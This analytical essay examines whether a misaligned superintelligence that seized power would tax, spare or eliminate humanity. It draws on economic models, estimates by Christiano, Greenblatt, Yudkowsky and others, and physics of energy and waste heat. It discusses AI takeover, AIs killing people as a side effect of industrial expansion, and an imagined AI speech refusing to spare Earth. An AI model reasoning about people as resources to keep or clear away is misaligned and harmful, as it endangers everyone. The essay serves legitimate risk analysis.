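With these numbers, an AI steals if its discount factor is below about 0.71, taxes if it is between 0.71 and 0.96, and clears people away if it is above 0.96. Thompson found the first switch, and the second comes from adding the option to clear people away.

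Now suppose the same resources would earn the AI only 8 units per period without people. Clearing would then leave the AI worse off however patient it was, even if clearing required no spending, because its income would fall from 10 to 8. If clearing takes 40 units and the discount factor is 0.99, clearing would be worth 752, against 1,000 for taxing.

For a sufficiently patient AI, the choice therefore depends on whether *R* is larger than *T*. If it is, some discount factor below 1 satisfies the condition no matter how much clearing costs, but if *R* is smaller, none does. Raising *K* from 40 to 400 in the example would only move the threshold from about 0.96 to about 0.995, so a high clearing cost would protect people from a fairly patient AI but not from a more patient one.

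### What patience protects people from

The more an AI cares about the future, the less reason it has to steal from people, because theft brings a gain now and a loss later. Displacing people brings a loss now, but if *R* is larger than *T* it brings a gain later, so an AI that cares more about the future has more reason to do it.

Thompson expects a digital mind to be very patient. That patience helps people if they are worth more as taxpayers than their resources would be worth without them, but it makes their removal more likely if they are worth less.

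It also complicates a warning he gives to AI designers. Some researchers have suggested building AIs that care only about the short term, because such AIs would have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, since a powerful AI with no interest in the future would have no reason to hold back from plunder. This is true in his model, but with clearing added and *R* above *T*, a very patient AI is dangerous too, and people in the example are safest under an AI of middling patience. Designers could not confidently aim for that range, because it depends on what an AI would earn from people and from their resources, both of which they would have to estimate in advance.

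The risk of losing power can lead a patient AI to tax people rather than displace them. In the example, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would clear people away. If it saw a 10 percent chance each period of losing its territory, it would act as if its discount factor were about 0.89 and tax them instead, because it would not be sure of keeping the land long enough to recover its costs.

The example understates the return on clearing because it assumes the AI covers the whole clearing cost from its own resources. An AI that removed people would presumably keep what they owned. Suppose it takes the same 30 units that a thief would. Its initial sacrifice falls from 50 units to 20, and its return rises from 4 percent to 10 percent. The threshold for clearing drops from about 0.96 to about 0.91, so some AIs that would have taxed people would now remove them. If people owned 50 units, their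 wealth would cover both the clearing cost and the first period's lost tax, so any AI that cared about the next period at all would do better by clearing than by taxing.

An AI might also have to spend resources guarding against people. Soares points out that a humanity that has built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks an AI would find it easier to get rid of people than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. In the model, the cost of watching them comes out of the tax. If it were 3 units per period, the AI would keep only 7 of its 10. An AI with a discount factor above about 0.98 would then gain by clearing people from resources that earn 8 without them, which it would otherwise leave alone. A commenter on Soares's post disputed the size of the cost, arguing that even several AI guards per person would need little energy compared with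 what people need to live.

This arithmetic doesn't show that *R* is larger than *T*. Yudkowsky says it would be rather odd if Earth could use its sunlight to produce more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could produce from the same sunlight. Soares says that people are probably not the best possible trading partners. Both remarks rest on the idea that human bodies evolved to survive and reproduce, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if they were also the best way to turn energy into whatever an AI wanted.

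That is a good reason to expect *R* to exceed *T* eventually if the AI can build nearly anything, but a weaker one if it has just come to power and still relies on people to run mines and power stations. In a discussion of the Effective Altruism Forum post *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one participant argued that if AIs were perfect substitutes for people and needed fewer resources, it would make sense to get rid of people and use what sustained them to run more AIs. Another agreed, but called perfect substitution a very big "if", and pointed out that chess players still have jobs although chess engines play far better and cost far less.

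The chess example does not carry over well to an AI ruler. Professional players earn a living because other people enjoy watching people play, and an AI that cares nothing for humans would not enjoy it. But the doubt about substitution is fair. An AI that beats people at most tasks may still need them for the rest, and *T* would stay high as long as those tasks were important to it.

The rule also treats *R* and *T* as fixed, but an AI that was improving its machines would expect *R* to rise. Suppose *R* is 8 for the first fifty periods and 12 after that. A patient AI would tax people for about fifty periods and then displace them. Until shortly before it did so, it would look exactly like Thompson's rational autocrat.

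## The case that keeping humanity costs almost nothing

When *R* was 12 and *T* was 10, an AI that kept its people gave up 2 units per period. If it also earned 2 billion units per period from the rest of space, that loss would be about a billionth of its income. Comparing *R* with *T* leaves out how small the loss is relative to the AI's income, which supporters of the cheap-preservation view think matters a great deal.

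### A hundred dollars a year

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would make an AI richer by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from industrializing slightly faster, because the AI would no longer have to keep Earth livable. Soares had asked whether an AI could get more energy out of living things than it would spend collecting it, but Christiano dismissed the energy in the biosphere as negligible.

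Humanity earns about $100 trillion a year. A trillionth of that is about $100, and a billionth is about $100,000, which might pay for one civil servant. Christiano thinks most societies would spend far more than $100 on many goals, including preserving the environment, sparing strangers they mostly don't care about, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

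If keeping humanity takes so few resources, their value hardly affects the AI's decision. Even a slight preference for or against people's survival would outweigh what the AI could gain by removing them. Christiano thinks an AI would quite likely care about people a little, because it would know humanity as the civilization that built it and because he expects its preferences to be messy. He could accept odds as low as 50 percent that an AI would care at all, but not 10 percent.

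He thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people. He considered the most likely cause to be war between powerful AIs, in which a small head start could decide who wins. He also worried about weak AIs that could not win without killing people, and about AIs with some awkward preference, such as turning Earth in particular into a datacenter. He thought it was possible, but less likely than any of these, that an indifferent AI would kill everyone for their resources.

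Carl Shulman, another longtime writer on AI risk, agreed with nearly all of this. He argued that several AI guards per person would take few resources. The guards could also run the habitat where people lived, and they would be extra copies of security systems the AI would already have everywhere else. If he is right, once the AI is firmly in control, the danger people pose adds very little to the resources needed to keep them. He also saw no need to confine people to the solar system or to primitive technology, since an AI would need few resources to avoid either restriction.

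### What the smallest payment buys

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt compared several ways of keeping people by the share they would take of all the resources that AIs from Earth could eventually reach. Keeping Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth. Wrecking the planet but keeping people alive in shelters would take less than that. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running the minds as software, might take about a trillionth, or even less.

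An AI with a very slight motive to keep humanity has no reason to use more resources than it needs to satisfy that motive. If it would give up a billionth of its resources, it might leave the planet alone, but if it would give up only a few trillionths, it might upload everybody and then take the planet apart.

Not everyone would count being uploaded as survival. Greenblatt counts an uploaded person as alive if they agreed to it or would accept it on reflection, and as dead otherwise. In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* on LessWrong, one reader replied that most people, given their current beliefs, would regard being uploaded without their consent as closer to death. Greenblatt thought this mattered little. He argued that shelters and uploads both mainly require the AI to pause briefly while it rounds people up, so an AI willing to accept that delay for uploads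 would probably accept it for shelters too. After the pause, he thought, the AI could give people an entire star using less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources within its reach.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, another forum post, also expects people to survive, though without power, if AIs endorse human welfare even slightly. It compares their position to that of wild animals and observes that the species people are now driving toward extinction are the ones that are costly to preserve in some way. The comparison supports the idea that the cost of preservation matters, although many of those species had people who cared about them quite a lot.

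### Half of humanity, on average

Greenblatt also guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of people would die on average. He puts the chance of human extinction at 25 percent in that case, counting it as extinction if the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. He describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

Like Soares, he expects that AIs with no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably as a side effect of industrial expansion. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that AIs will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 percent chance that such a motive would fail to save them. Together, these estimates give a roughly 70 percent chance (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68) that such a motive exists and is enough.

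Impatience, a race between AIs, or neglect could make a small motive fail. People and organizations are bad at acting on minor wishes unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take few resources, and an AI might likewise never get around to saving humanity. Greenblatt finds this plausible but unlikely, since an AI managing a huge industrial expansion might be better able than people to attend to small things.

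He adjusts for perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs care much more about people, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on them, which lowers the failure rate from 20 percent to about 15. He also adjusts for the possibility that they have no interest in rapid expansion. These adjustments give his figures for deaths from industrial expansion, to which he adds two other causes of death.

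| Cause | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No figure; kills 25% of people on average | 5% |

The figures in the last row assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Together the three causes give roughly a 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases about 35 percent of people die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings the average share of people who die to about half.

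A slight motive to spare people helps mainly with the first row. An AI willing to spend only a billionth of its resources on sparing people would still kill them if it needed to do so to win, or if it wanted them dead as an end in itself. So even if Greenblatt is right about how few resources it would take to keep people alive, many could die before the AI was secure enough for that to matter.

The result is very sensitive to the 85 percent. One reader of the Redwood version accepted the reasoning but could not put the chance that AIs would care even a little above 10 to 15 percent. At 15 percent, the chance that a small motive exists and is enough falls from about 70 percent to 12 percent. Greenblatt also revised his own guesses. In the LessWrong discussion, he later gave about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons to spend at least a ten-billionth of their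 resources on people, though elsewhere in the thread he guessed 50 percent for a similar claim. His revised estimate was a 35 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, and a 25 percent chance that it would cause something close to extinction.

John Clark Levin (2026), in a reply on LessWrong, doubts that an AI would kill billions of people by accident and leave the rest alive. He argues that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and either they would stop the AI in time or it would exterminate them to end the threat. The middle outcome would require an AI that cared just enough to disarm people gently, but too little to mind killing most of them. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

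Levin expects a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people on average. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate shares of distant galaxies, because AIs that defy people today have usually slipped into a delusional or malicious persona. His point about resistance affects the resources needed to spare people as well as the odds, because the AI would have to subdue them without killing them. Shulman's guards would take few resources only if the AI had already won.

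### The man with $170 billion

In his best-known reply, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that has built a shell around the Sun to catch all its light. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sky, so the AI would lose only that share of the light by leaving a hole for Earth. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, was worth $170 billion at the time, and the same share of his wealth is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send you $77 just because it is such a small part of his fortune.

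Yudkowsky's comparison answers only the claim, which Soares also addressed, that Earth is safe because the solar system is so big. Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie, but so could someone with far less money, so his wealth explains very little about whether he buys it. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did care about people, the solar system would not need to be large, because a fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth would be enough to keep everyone alive.

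Several readers of the essay objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his giving at around $100 million, which is about 0.06 percent of $170 billion and over a million times the share Yudkowsky was discussing. It would therefore have been correct to guess that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate. Others replied that he chooses what to fund, such as the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, and that any given person is unlikely to be chosen. Even if he gave out $77 at random, he would run out of money after about 2 billion gifts, and there are far more than 2 billion things a person could spend $77 on.

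Asking for money is also different from asking to keep what you have. Arnault can ignore nearly everyone on Earth without making a decision about any of them, but an AI that takes over has to do something about humanity, even if it only builds its shell without a hole to let sunlight reach Earth. One reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction.

Another reader replied with an imagined speech in which a distant descendant of today's AIs refuses to spare Earth. The AI says its many AI predecessors also have claims, and asks why the humans who came before them deserve a planet when humans never set aside Africa for the other apes. It says people made parks mostly on land of little value and mostly for their own enjoyment. It adds that a simulation of humanity would serve its research just as well and use fewer resources.

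Christiano and Greenblatt claim that a superintelligence would probably have some slight wish to preserve humanity, and that a slight wish would be enough because preserving humanity would take so few resources. Yudkowsky is right that needing few resources doesn't create the wish, but Christiano and Greenblatt expect the wish to exist for other reasons. The comparison with Arnault refutes neither claim, though the second is harder to assess.

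### A share or an amount?

Suppose preserving Earth means an AI giving up a billionth of everything it could ever reach. If it could reach a billion galaxies, it would give up one galaxy, with perhaps a hundred billion stars. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI could care slightly about people and still prefer the galaxy. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents, and have no special taste for variety, you buy peaches every time rather than buying apples 1 percent of the time.

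Greenblatt replied that by "slight caring" he meant caring enough to give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources, however much that came to. He would call what the reader had described a "slight preference". He and the reader were using the same words for two different kinds of AI, both of which can be described exactly.

Let *W* be all the resources an AI can reach, *c* the share of them it would lose by keeping people, and *v* the value it places on people's survival. If its satisfaction is *W* + *v*, each extra star is worth as much to it as the last one. Keeping people costs it *cW*, so it keeps them only if

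*v* > *cW*.

If its satisfaction is ln(*W*) + *v*, where ln is the natural logarithm, each doubling of its resources is worth the same to it, so an extra star matters less the more stars it has. Giving up a small share *c* then costs it about *c*, however rich it is, and it keeps people if

*v* > *c*.

If *v* is one millionth for both AIs, they behave identically while each can reach only a single star, and each would give up to a millionth of that star for humanity's sake. They behave differently once they can reach a billion galaxies.

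| | AI that values extra stars equally | AI that values each doubling equally |
|---|---|---|
| Most it would pay with one star in reach | A millionth of a star | A millionth of a star |
| Most it would pay with a billion galaxies in reach | A millionth of a star | About 1,000 galaxies |
| Cost of preserving Earth | One galaxy | One galaxy |
| Decision | Takes the galaxy | Preserves Earth |

An AI of the first kind can seem quite generous and still let everyone die. A reader of the Redwood version imagined an AI that counts each human it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it uses as a gain of 1,000. To that AI, killing 8 billion people would be as bad as losing 8 million stars. It would give up the solar system to avoid killing them, but not a galaxy. It would not even keep people as uploads if that took Greenblatt's figure of a trillionth of its resources, since a trillionth of a billion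 galaxies is still 100 million stars.

The argument that an AI gives up little by keeping people, because the universe is vast, works only if the AI cares less about each further part of the universe as it gets more. If it doesn't, a bigger universe means it gives up more, because slowing its expansion to spare people forfeits more galaxies.

Greenblatt admits that an AI concerned only with how matter ends up arranged would have no reason to favor the people already using some of it. He doubts that all advanced minds would be like that. Even fairly strict utilitarians, he says, would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. His critics in the discussion accepted this about people but not about AIs. One thought that judging gains by their share of the total, rather than their absolute size, suited humans and committees but not a typical agent trained by reinforcement learning,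 a method that rewards an AI for getting results. Another thought that indifference to scale would badly impair an AI at much of its other work, so a superintelligence was unlikely to have it.

Nobody has direct evidence about which kind of AI a superintelligence would be, and watching how today's systems treat people may not help much, because the two kinds in the table behave alike while they have few resources. Developers might be able to influence which kind they get. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies try to make their AIs risk-averse in resources, meaning that each further gain matters less to them than the one before. The aim is to make it possible to pay a misaligned AI to cooperate, since a risk-averse AI would take a modest, reliable payment over a gamble on seizing everything. The paper suggests that the same trait helps explain why people so rarely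 try to take over the world. A small incentive would be enough to persuade such an AI to keep people, but it would also be less likely to take over, so the AIs that did take over might mostly be of the other kind.

Even an AI that gives a share of its resources to each thing it cares about might have so many minor concerns that people's share would be too small. If it divided its resources equally among a trillion concerns, people would get a trillionth, which might be enough to keep them as uploads but not to leave Earth alone.

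### Caring about people in the wrong way

An AI's slight motive to preserve people would also have to be a motive to keep them in a condition they would want. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would be. They argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another, so it would not act on a small preference for preserving people in isolation from the rest. They note that many conservationists would gladly edit nature to remove parasites and the mosquitoes that kill children. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change it.

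They also list ways in which an AI could satisfy a small preference for "free people getting what they want." It could grant every wish within a fixed energy budget until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It could hold people forever to the values of the 2020s. It could also count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. These examples are illustrations, not forecasts, of how differently an AI that "cares a little" could act. Soares had told Christiano he thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he did not count an improved copy of humanity as humanity surviving.

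The reply is that an AI might respect people without wanting a world with humans in it. A reader of Soares's post suggested that AIs trained on human culture could pick up a general reluctance to trample on beings that already exist. Such an AI would not create humans, but it would leave existing ones alone, just as it would leave alone a planet of intelligent octopuses. This avoids the problem of edits, because the AI is not trying to produce the best possible humans.

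Greenblatt similarly thinks an AI could easily come to give a little weight to what existing intelligent beings want, even if its developers did only the alignment work their business required. A critic called this a very narrow target and said that if AIs had a decent chance of hitting it, the alignment problem would be 90 percent solved. Greenblatt pointed out that humans hit it, at least partly. The critic answered, correctly, that this was generalizing from one example, though we have no other example of a species that could wipe out most others and sometimes chooses not to.

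### Motives a revenue-maximizer could have

An AI that wants only revenue would be unmoved by most of this. It would take the extra 2 units per period whether its other income was 20 units or 2 billion. Suppose, though, that keeping people brings it some further benefit worth *m* per period, apart from their taxes. A sufficiently patient AI will then keep them if

*T* + *m* > *R*.

With *T* = 10 and *R* = 12, *m* must be more than 2. That is tiny compared with an income of 2 billion, but it still needs a source.

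The simplest reason an AI might give up income to keep humans is that it cares about them, but then it is no longer purely maximizing revenue. Anyone who relies on this reason is disputing the assumption that the AI cares nothing for humans, not the economics of displacement.

Payment from someone else does count as revenue. The AI might one day meet aliens who would pay to find humanity alive. Some writers also take seriously acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each expects the other to reason in the same way. In Christiano's example, people who kept control of their AIs, perhaps in another part of a very large universe, could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated humanity, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to be kind.

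Greenblatt estimated about a 75 percent chance that some kind of trade would make it worthwhile for an AI to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on people. That figure assumes that the AI takes acausal trade seriously and that nobody outbids the parties trading on people's behalf. Soares said one such theory looked like mumbo-jumbo whenever he examined it closely, though he finds it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens. Another skeptic, commenting on the Redwood version, thought the buyers would have to regret the loss of humans in particular, in a way that a trillion other happy beings could not make up for.

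Some buyers might pay for a flourishing human civilization, but others might prefer an unaltered recording of humanity as it was in the year of the takeover, or a human zoo. An AI that did not yet know who its customers were would have reason to keep whatever it could sell to most of them.

Uncertainty about other civilizations could give an AI a reason to spare humanity even if nobody ever paid it to. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors*, a LessWrong post about artificial superintelligence, draws on a model by Robin Hanson which implies that humanity may have appeared early in cosmic history and that other expanding civilizations are still to come. An AI that expected to meet them might spare humanity to show that it was stable and capable of restraint. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the point by asking whether Arnault would kill his own mother for $77 if he expected other billionaires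 to find out.

Even a very small chance of being penalized for killing humanity could give an AI enough reason to spare it. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-100,000 chance that, if it killed its creators, some powerful neighbor would refuse to deal with it and it would lose a thousandth of everything it had. Its expected loss is a hundred-millionth of what it has, ten times what Greenblatt thinks it would give up by sparing Earth. But the same method can justify almost anything. Some neighbors might not care how an AI treated beings too weak to bargain, and others might admire an AI that wasted nothing. Keeping people is justified only if the expected benefits exceed the expected penalties by more than the resources the AI gives up, and nobody knows how to estimate the benefits or the penalties.

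An AI might also hesitate because extinction is permanent and people could turn out to be useful later, for science or trade. But it could keep that option open by storing brain scans without running them.

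## How much land, energy and matter people use

People use almost none of the solar system's energy and matter, but a large share of the usable land on Earth. Those who argue that a superintelligence could preserve humans with few of its resources rely on the first comparison, while those who argue that it would displace them rely on something closer to the second, so both can use accurate figures and still disagree about how much people use.

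### The human share, and of what

A human body runs on about 100 watts, the figure Yudkowsky uses in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, so 8 billion bodies run on about 0.8 terawatts (trillion watts). People use far more energy outside their bodies. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, and fossil fuels provided 86 percent of it. That total is equivalent to an average of 19 terawatts, or about 2,300 watts per person.

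Sunlight reaches Earth at a rate of about 173,500 terawatts, according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), which calculates how soon growing energy demand would reach physical limits. The figures for land and mass below are round numbers. Habitable land excludes ice and barren ground such as desert. Built things are the buildings, roads, machines and other objects now in use.

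| | Amount | Share of a smaller total | Share of a larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy** | | **of sunlight reaching Earth** | **of the Sun's output** |
| Human bodies | 0.8 TW | 0.0005% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Present energy supply | 19 TW | 0.01% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 173,500 TW | 100% | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's output | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ TW | – | 100% |
| **Land** | | **of habitable land** | **of Earth's surface** |
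| Crops | 16 million km² | 15% | 3% |
| Pasture | 32 million km² | 30% | 6% |
| Settlements | 1 million km² | 1% | 0.2% |
| **Matter** | | **of Earth's crust** | **of the planet** |
| Human bodies | 4 × 10¹¹ kg | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Built things | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kg | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The crust | 2.5 × 10²² kg | 100% | 0.4% |
| The planet | 6 × 10²⁴ kg | – | 100% |

Land is the only resource people already hold a large share of. They farm or graze nearly half of the habitable land, so an AI that wanted good land on Earth would soon be competing with them for it.

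Habitability is a human standard, and machines need neither soil nor rain. About 28 million square kilometers of land are barren. If an AI covered half of that with solar panels that delivered an average of 50 watts per square meter over day and night, it would have 700 terawatts, about 37 times what people use now, without using any farmland. Farms and settlements cover only about a tenth of the planet's surface, including the oceans.

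The figure of 19 terawatts leaves out the sunlight that grows food. Farmland covers a little over 9 percent of Earth's surface. If it receives a proportional share of the sunlight, that is about 16,000 terawatts, more than 800 times the energy people get from fuels, dams, solar panels and other sources. So people use 0.01 percent or 9 percent of the energy reaching Earth, depending on whether you count the sunlight on their fields. The larger figure is the relevant one for an AI that wanted to put solar panels on farmland.

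Matter is different because people use so little of it. Everything they have built comes to about 130 tonnes per person, and Earth's crust has more than 20 million times the total mass. An AI would hardly need to take cities apart for their steel and concrete, but it might want the ground underneath them. In *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, Peters (2025) estimated that a partial Dyson sphere, a set of solar collectors around the Sun, would need 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon to turn 4 percent of the Sun's power into electricity. That is about five times the mass of Earth's crust. An AI could look for silicon on other planets, but if it took the silicon from Earth, people would lose the ground they live on, even though they use little of the planet's mass.

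### Earth's share of the sunlight

Yudkowsky's comparison with Bernard Arnault rests on the figure of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which takes only a little geometry to derive. Imagine a sphere centered on the Sun and just large enough to touch Earth. All of the Sun's light passes through it. If *D* is Earth's distance from the Sun, the sphere has an area of 4π*D*². Earth blocks a disk of that area no wider than itself, which is π*R*² if *R* is Earth's radius. Its share of the light is therefore

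π*R*² ÷ 4π*D*² = (*R* ÷ 2*D*)².

Earth's radius (*R*) is about 6,370 kilometers and its distance from the Sun (*D*) is about 149.6 million kilometers, so *R* ÷ 2*D* is 0.0000213. The square of that is 4.53 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one part in 2.2 billion.

This figure is a share of one star's output. The estimates of a billionth or less in the last section are shares of everything that AIs from Earth could ever reach, so it is a coincidence that the figures are close.

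The share also understates what an AI would have to do to keep Earth as it is, because the energy a shell around the Sun collects ends up as heat, whatever the AI uses it for, and the shell must give that heat off as infrared light. If the shell lay inside Earth's orbit and radiated evenly in all directions, Earth would catch its usual 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of this infrared. The planet would go dark but would not necessarily freeze, as Soares expected. If the AI also left a hole for sunlight, Earth would receive about twice its normal power, which would warm it by roughly 50 °C. To keep the climate, the AI would need both to leave the hole and to aim its waste heat away from Earth.

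Peters found a milder version of the same problem. He concluded that life on Earth could continue only if the sphere extended beyond Earth's orbit, and that even then it would warm the planet. His partial sphere, at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, would raise Earth's temperature by a little less than 3 °C.

### Bodies, a way of life, or a biosphere

"Keeping people" could mean keeping their bodies alive, letting them live as they do now, or preserving the biosphere and its climate, and these require very different amounts of energy.

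Yudkowsky's 800 gigawatts, the 0.8 terawatts in the table, would keep everyone's body running. Leaving Earth all its sunlight takes more than 200,000 times as much. However, the 0.8 terawatts is the energy in food already grown, and plants store very little of the light that falls on them. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, a book about microscopic medical robots, estimated that all the world's vegetation captures about 140 terawatts, less than a thousandth of the sunlight reaching the planet. If an AI grew food with 1 percent of the light stored as edible energy, it would need about 80 terawatts of light to feed everyone. That is a hundred times Yudkowsky's figure but only about one part in 2,000 of Earth's sunlight.

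People now use 19 terawatts of power, plus farmland. Their energy use could fall quite a lot without anyone living worse. Phil MacDonald of Ember, an energy think tank, writes in a foreword to the Energy Institute's review that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is currently lost as heat, and that an electric vehicle needs less than a third of the energy of one with a combustion engine.

The biosphere needs nearly all the sunlight, although living things store very little of it. The rest keeps the oceans liquid, drives the winds and evaporates the water that falls as rain. An AI could feed people in sealed buildings on a tiny part of this energy, but it could not sustain a rainforest or a monsoon on so little.

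A biosphere is also harder to share than land. An AI could take one valley and leave the next to its farmers, but if it overheated its own valley's climate for long, it would affect theirs too, because winds and ocean currents carry heat around the planet.

### Why machines would warm the planet

Nearly all the energy that machines use on Earth becomes heat, whatever they use it for. The planet can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it gets warmer. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, the power an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature, counted from absolute zero. If *T* is Earth's average surface temperature now, *P* is the sunlight it absorbs and *H* is the added heat, the new temperature is roughly

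*T* × (1 + *H* ÷ *P*)^¼.

Earth reflects about 30 percent of the sunlight that reaches it and absorbs the rest, about 121,000 terawatts. To radiate an extra 1 percent of that, about 1,200 terawatts, the planet would have to become about a quarter of a percent hotter. Its average surface temperature is about 288 degrees above absolute zero, or 15 °C, so it would warm by 0.7 °C.

The actual warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. Spread over the Earth's whole surface, 1,200 terawatts is 2.4 watts per square meter. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 more watts per square meter, and climate scientists' central estimate is that this would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. At that ratio, 1,200 terawatts of waste heat would warm it by a little under 2 °C.

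People would have to use 64 times as much energy as they do now, which is six doublings, to reach this point. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts present waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square meter, enough to warm Earth by only about a hundredth of a degree. *Limits to economic growth* (Murphy, 2022) puts the present imbalance from climate change at about 1 watt per square meter, so for now the carbon dioxide from burning fuel matters much more than the heat.

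The amount of heat that electricity adds to the planet depends on its source. A fusion plant releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in hydrogen. If it turns 40 percent of its heat into electricity, each unit of electricity adds 2.5 units of heat. Each unit of electricity that an AI generates in space and beams down adds at least one unit of heat, since none of that energy would otherwise have reached Earth. Balbi and Lingam explain that solar panels on the ground usually add less heat because much of the sunlight they absorb would have warmed the ground anyway.

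The amount of heat that solar panels add to the planet depends on what they cover. Suppose a panel absorbs 90 percent of the light that falls on it and turns 20 percent into electricity, which later becomes heat too. Dark soil might absorb 85 percent of the light, so for every 100 units of light, a panel placed there adds 5 units of heat and supplies 20 units of electricity, or 0.25 units of heat per unit of electricity. Pale desert sand might absorb only 65 percent, so a panel there adds 1.25 units of heat per unit of electricity, slightly more than the 1 unit that perfectly efficient power from space would add. Pale deserts are therefore among the worst places to put panels for keeping the planet cool, even though they look like free land.

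The sea is one of the best places for solar panels because it is darker than they are. If an AI covered a tenth of the ocean with panels that delivered an average of 35 watts per square meter, it would get more than 1,200 terawatts and add practically no heat. The water underneath would lose its light and much of the life there would die, but the climate might stay fit for people. An AI with a slight motive to spare people could choose this option, while an AI without one would use whichever source gave it the most energy for its effort.

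### How much industry Earth could hold

Such an AI would not run short of fuel. The oceans contain deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that could be used for fusion. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that this deuterium holds more than 20 million times as much energy as all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium combined. It would last about 400 million years at 1,200 terawatts, but the planet would become too hot to live on long before then.

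Freitas set the limit at about 1,000 terawatts, which he considered fairly liberal. He reported that climatologists had speculated that about 2,000 terawatts might melt the polar ice caps. His estimate is early and rough, but the calculation above gives similar results, with 2,000 terawatts warming Earth by about 3 °C once feedbacks are included. Balbi and Lingam consider larger changes, using rises of 6 °C and 42 °C as their two danger thresholds.

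| Heat from industry | Multiple of present use | Warming before feedbacks | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 TW | 1 | 0.01 °C | Present energy supply |
| 1,000 TW | 53 | 0.6 °C | Freitas's limit |
| 1,200 TW | 64 | 0.7 °C | 1 percent of absorbed sunlight |
| 2,000 TW | 105 | 1.2 °C | Possible loss of the ice caps |
| 10,000 TW | about 530 | 6 °C | Balbi and Lingam's lower mark |
| 88,000 TW | about 4,600 | 42 °C | Balbi and Lingam's higher mark |
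| 260,000 TW | about 14,000 | 85 °C | Surface at 100 °C, by Murphy's method |

The later rows probably overstate the heat needed, because the simple formula ignores the extra water vapor in warmer air. If each watt of heat warms the planet as much as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide, about 4,000 terawatts would be enough for 6 °C of warming.

How soon anyone reached these levels would depend mainly on how fast energy use grew. Murphy shows that if it grew 2.3 percent a year, roughly its pace over the past century, Earth's surface would reach 100 °C in just over 400 years. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate 67 years at 15 percent a year, a rate they take from the recent growth of data centers. Their formula leaves out the greenhouse effect, so they put the power use that would heat the surface to 100 °C at about 440,000 terawatts, compared with Murphy's 260,000. At 15 percent growth, this difference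 changes the date by less than four years.

A bigger problem is that the calculation applies the growth rate of data centers to all the energy people use, although data centers use only about 0.05 terawatts. If only data centers grew by 15 percent a year, they would take a little over a century to reach the same heat. Growth would presumably be faster if a superintelligence could build factories that built more factories. An industry that began with today's whole energy supply and doubled every year would pass 1,200 terawatts in about six years.

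Murphy does not think waste heat will ever become a real concern. He expects energy use to peak, possibly within decades, because its growth has depended on fossil fuels that will run down. This forecast is reasonable for a human economy, but it would not apply to an AI that could get energy by fusing deuterium.

An AI with fusion could come into conflict with people over heat long before it needed their land. If its power stations released 1,000 watts of heat per square meter of their sites, 1,200 terawatts would take up 1.2 million square kilometers, an area equal to about 1 percent of habitable land. The AI could build all of them on barren ground, but their heat would still warm the planet by nearly 2 °C.

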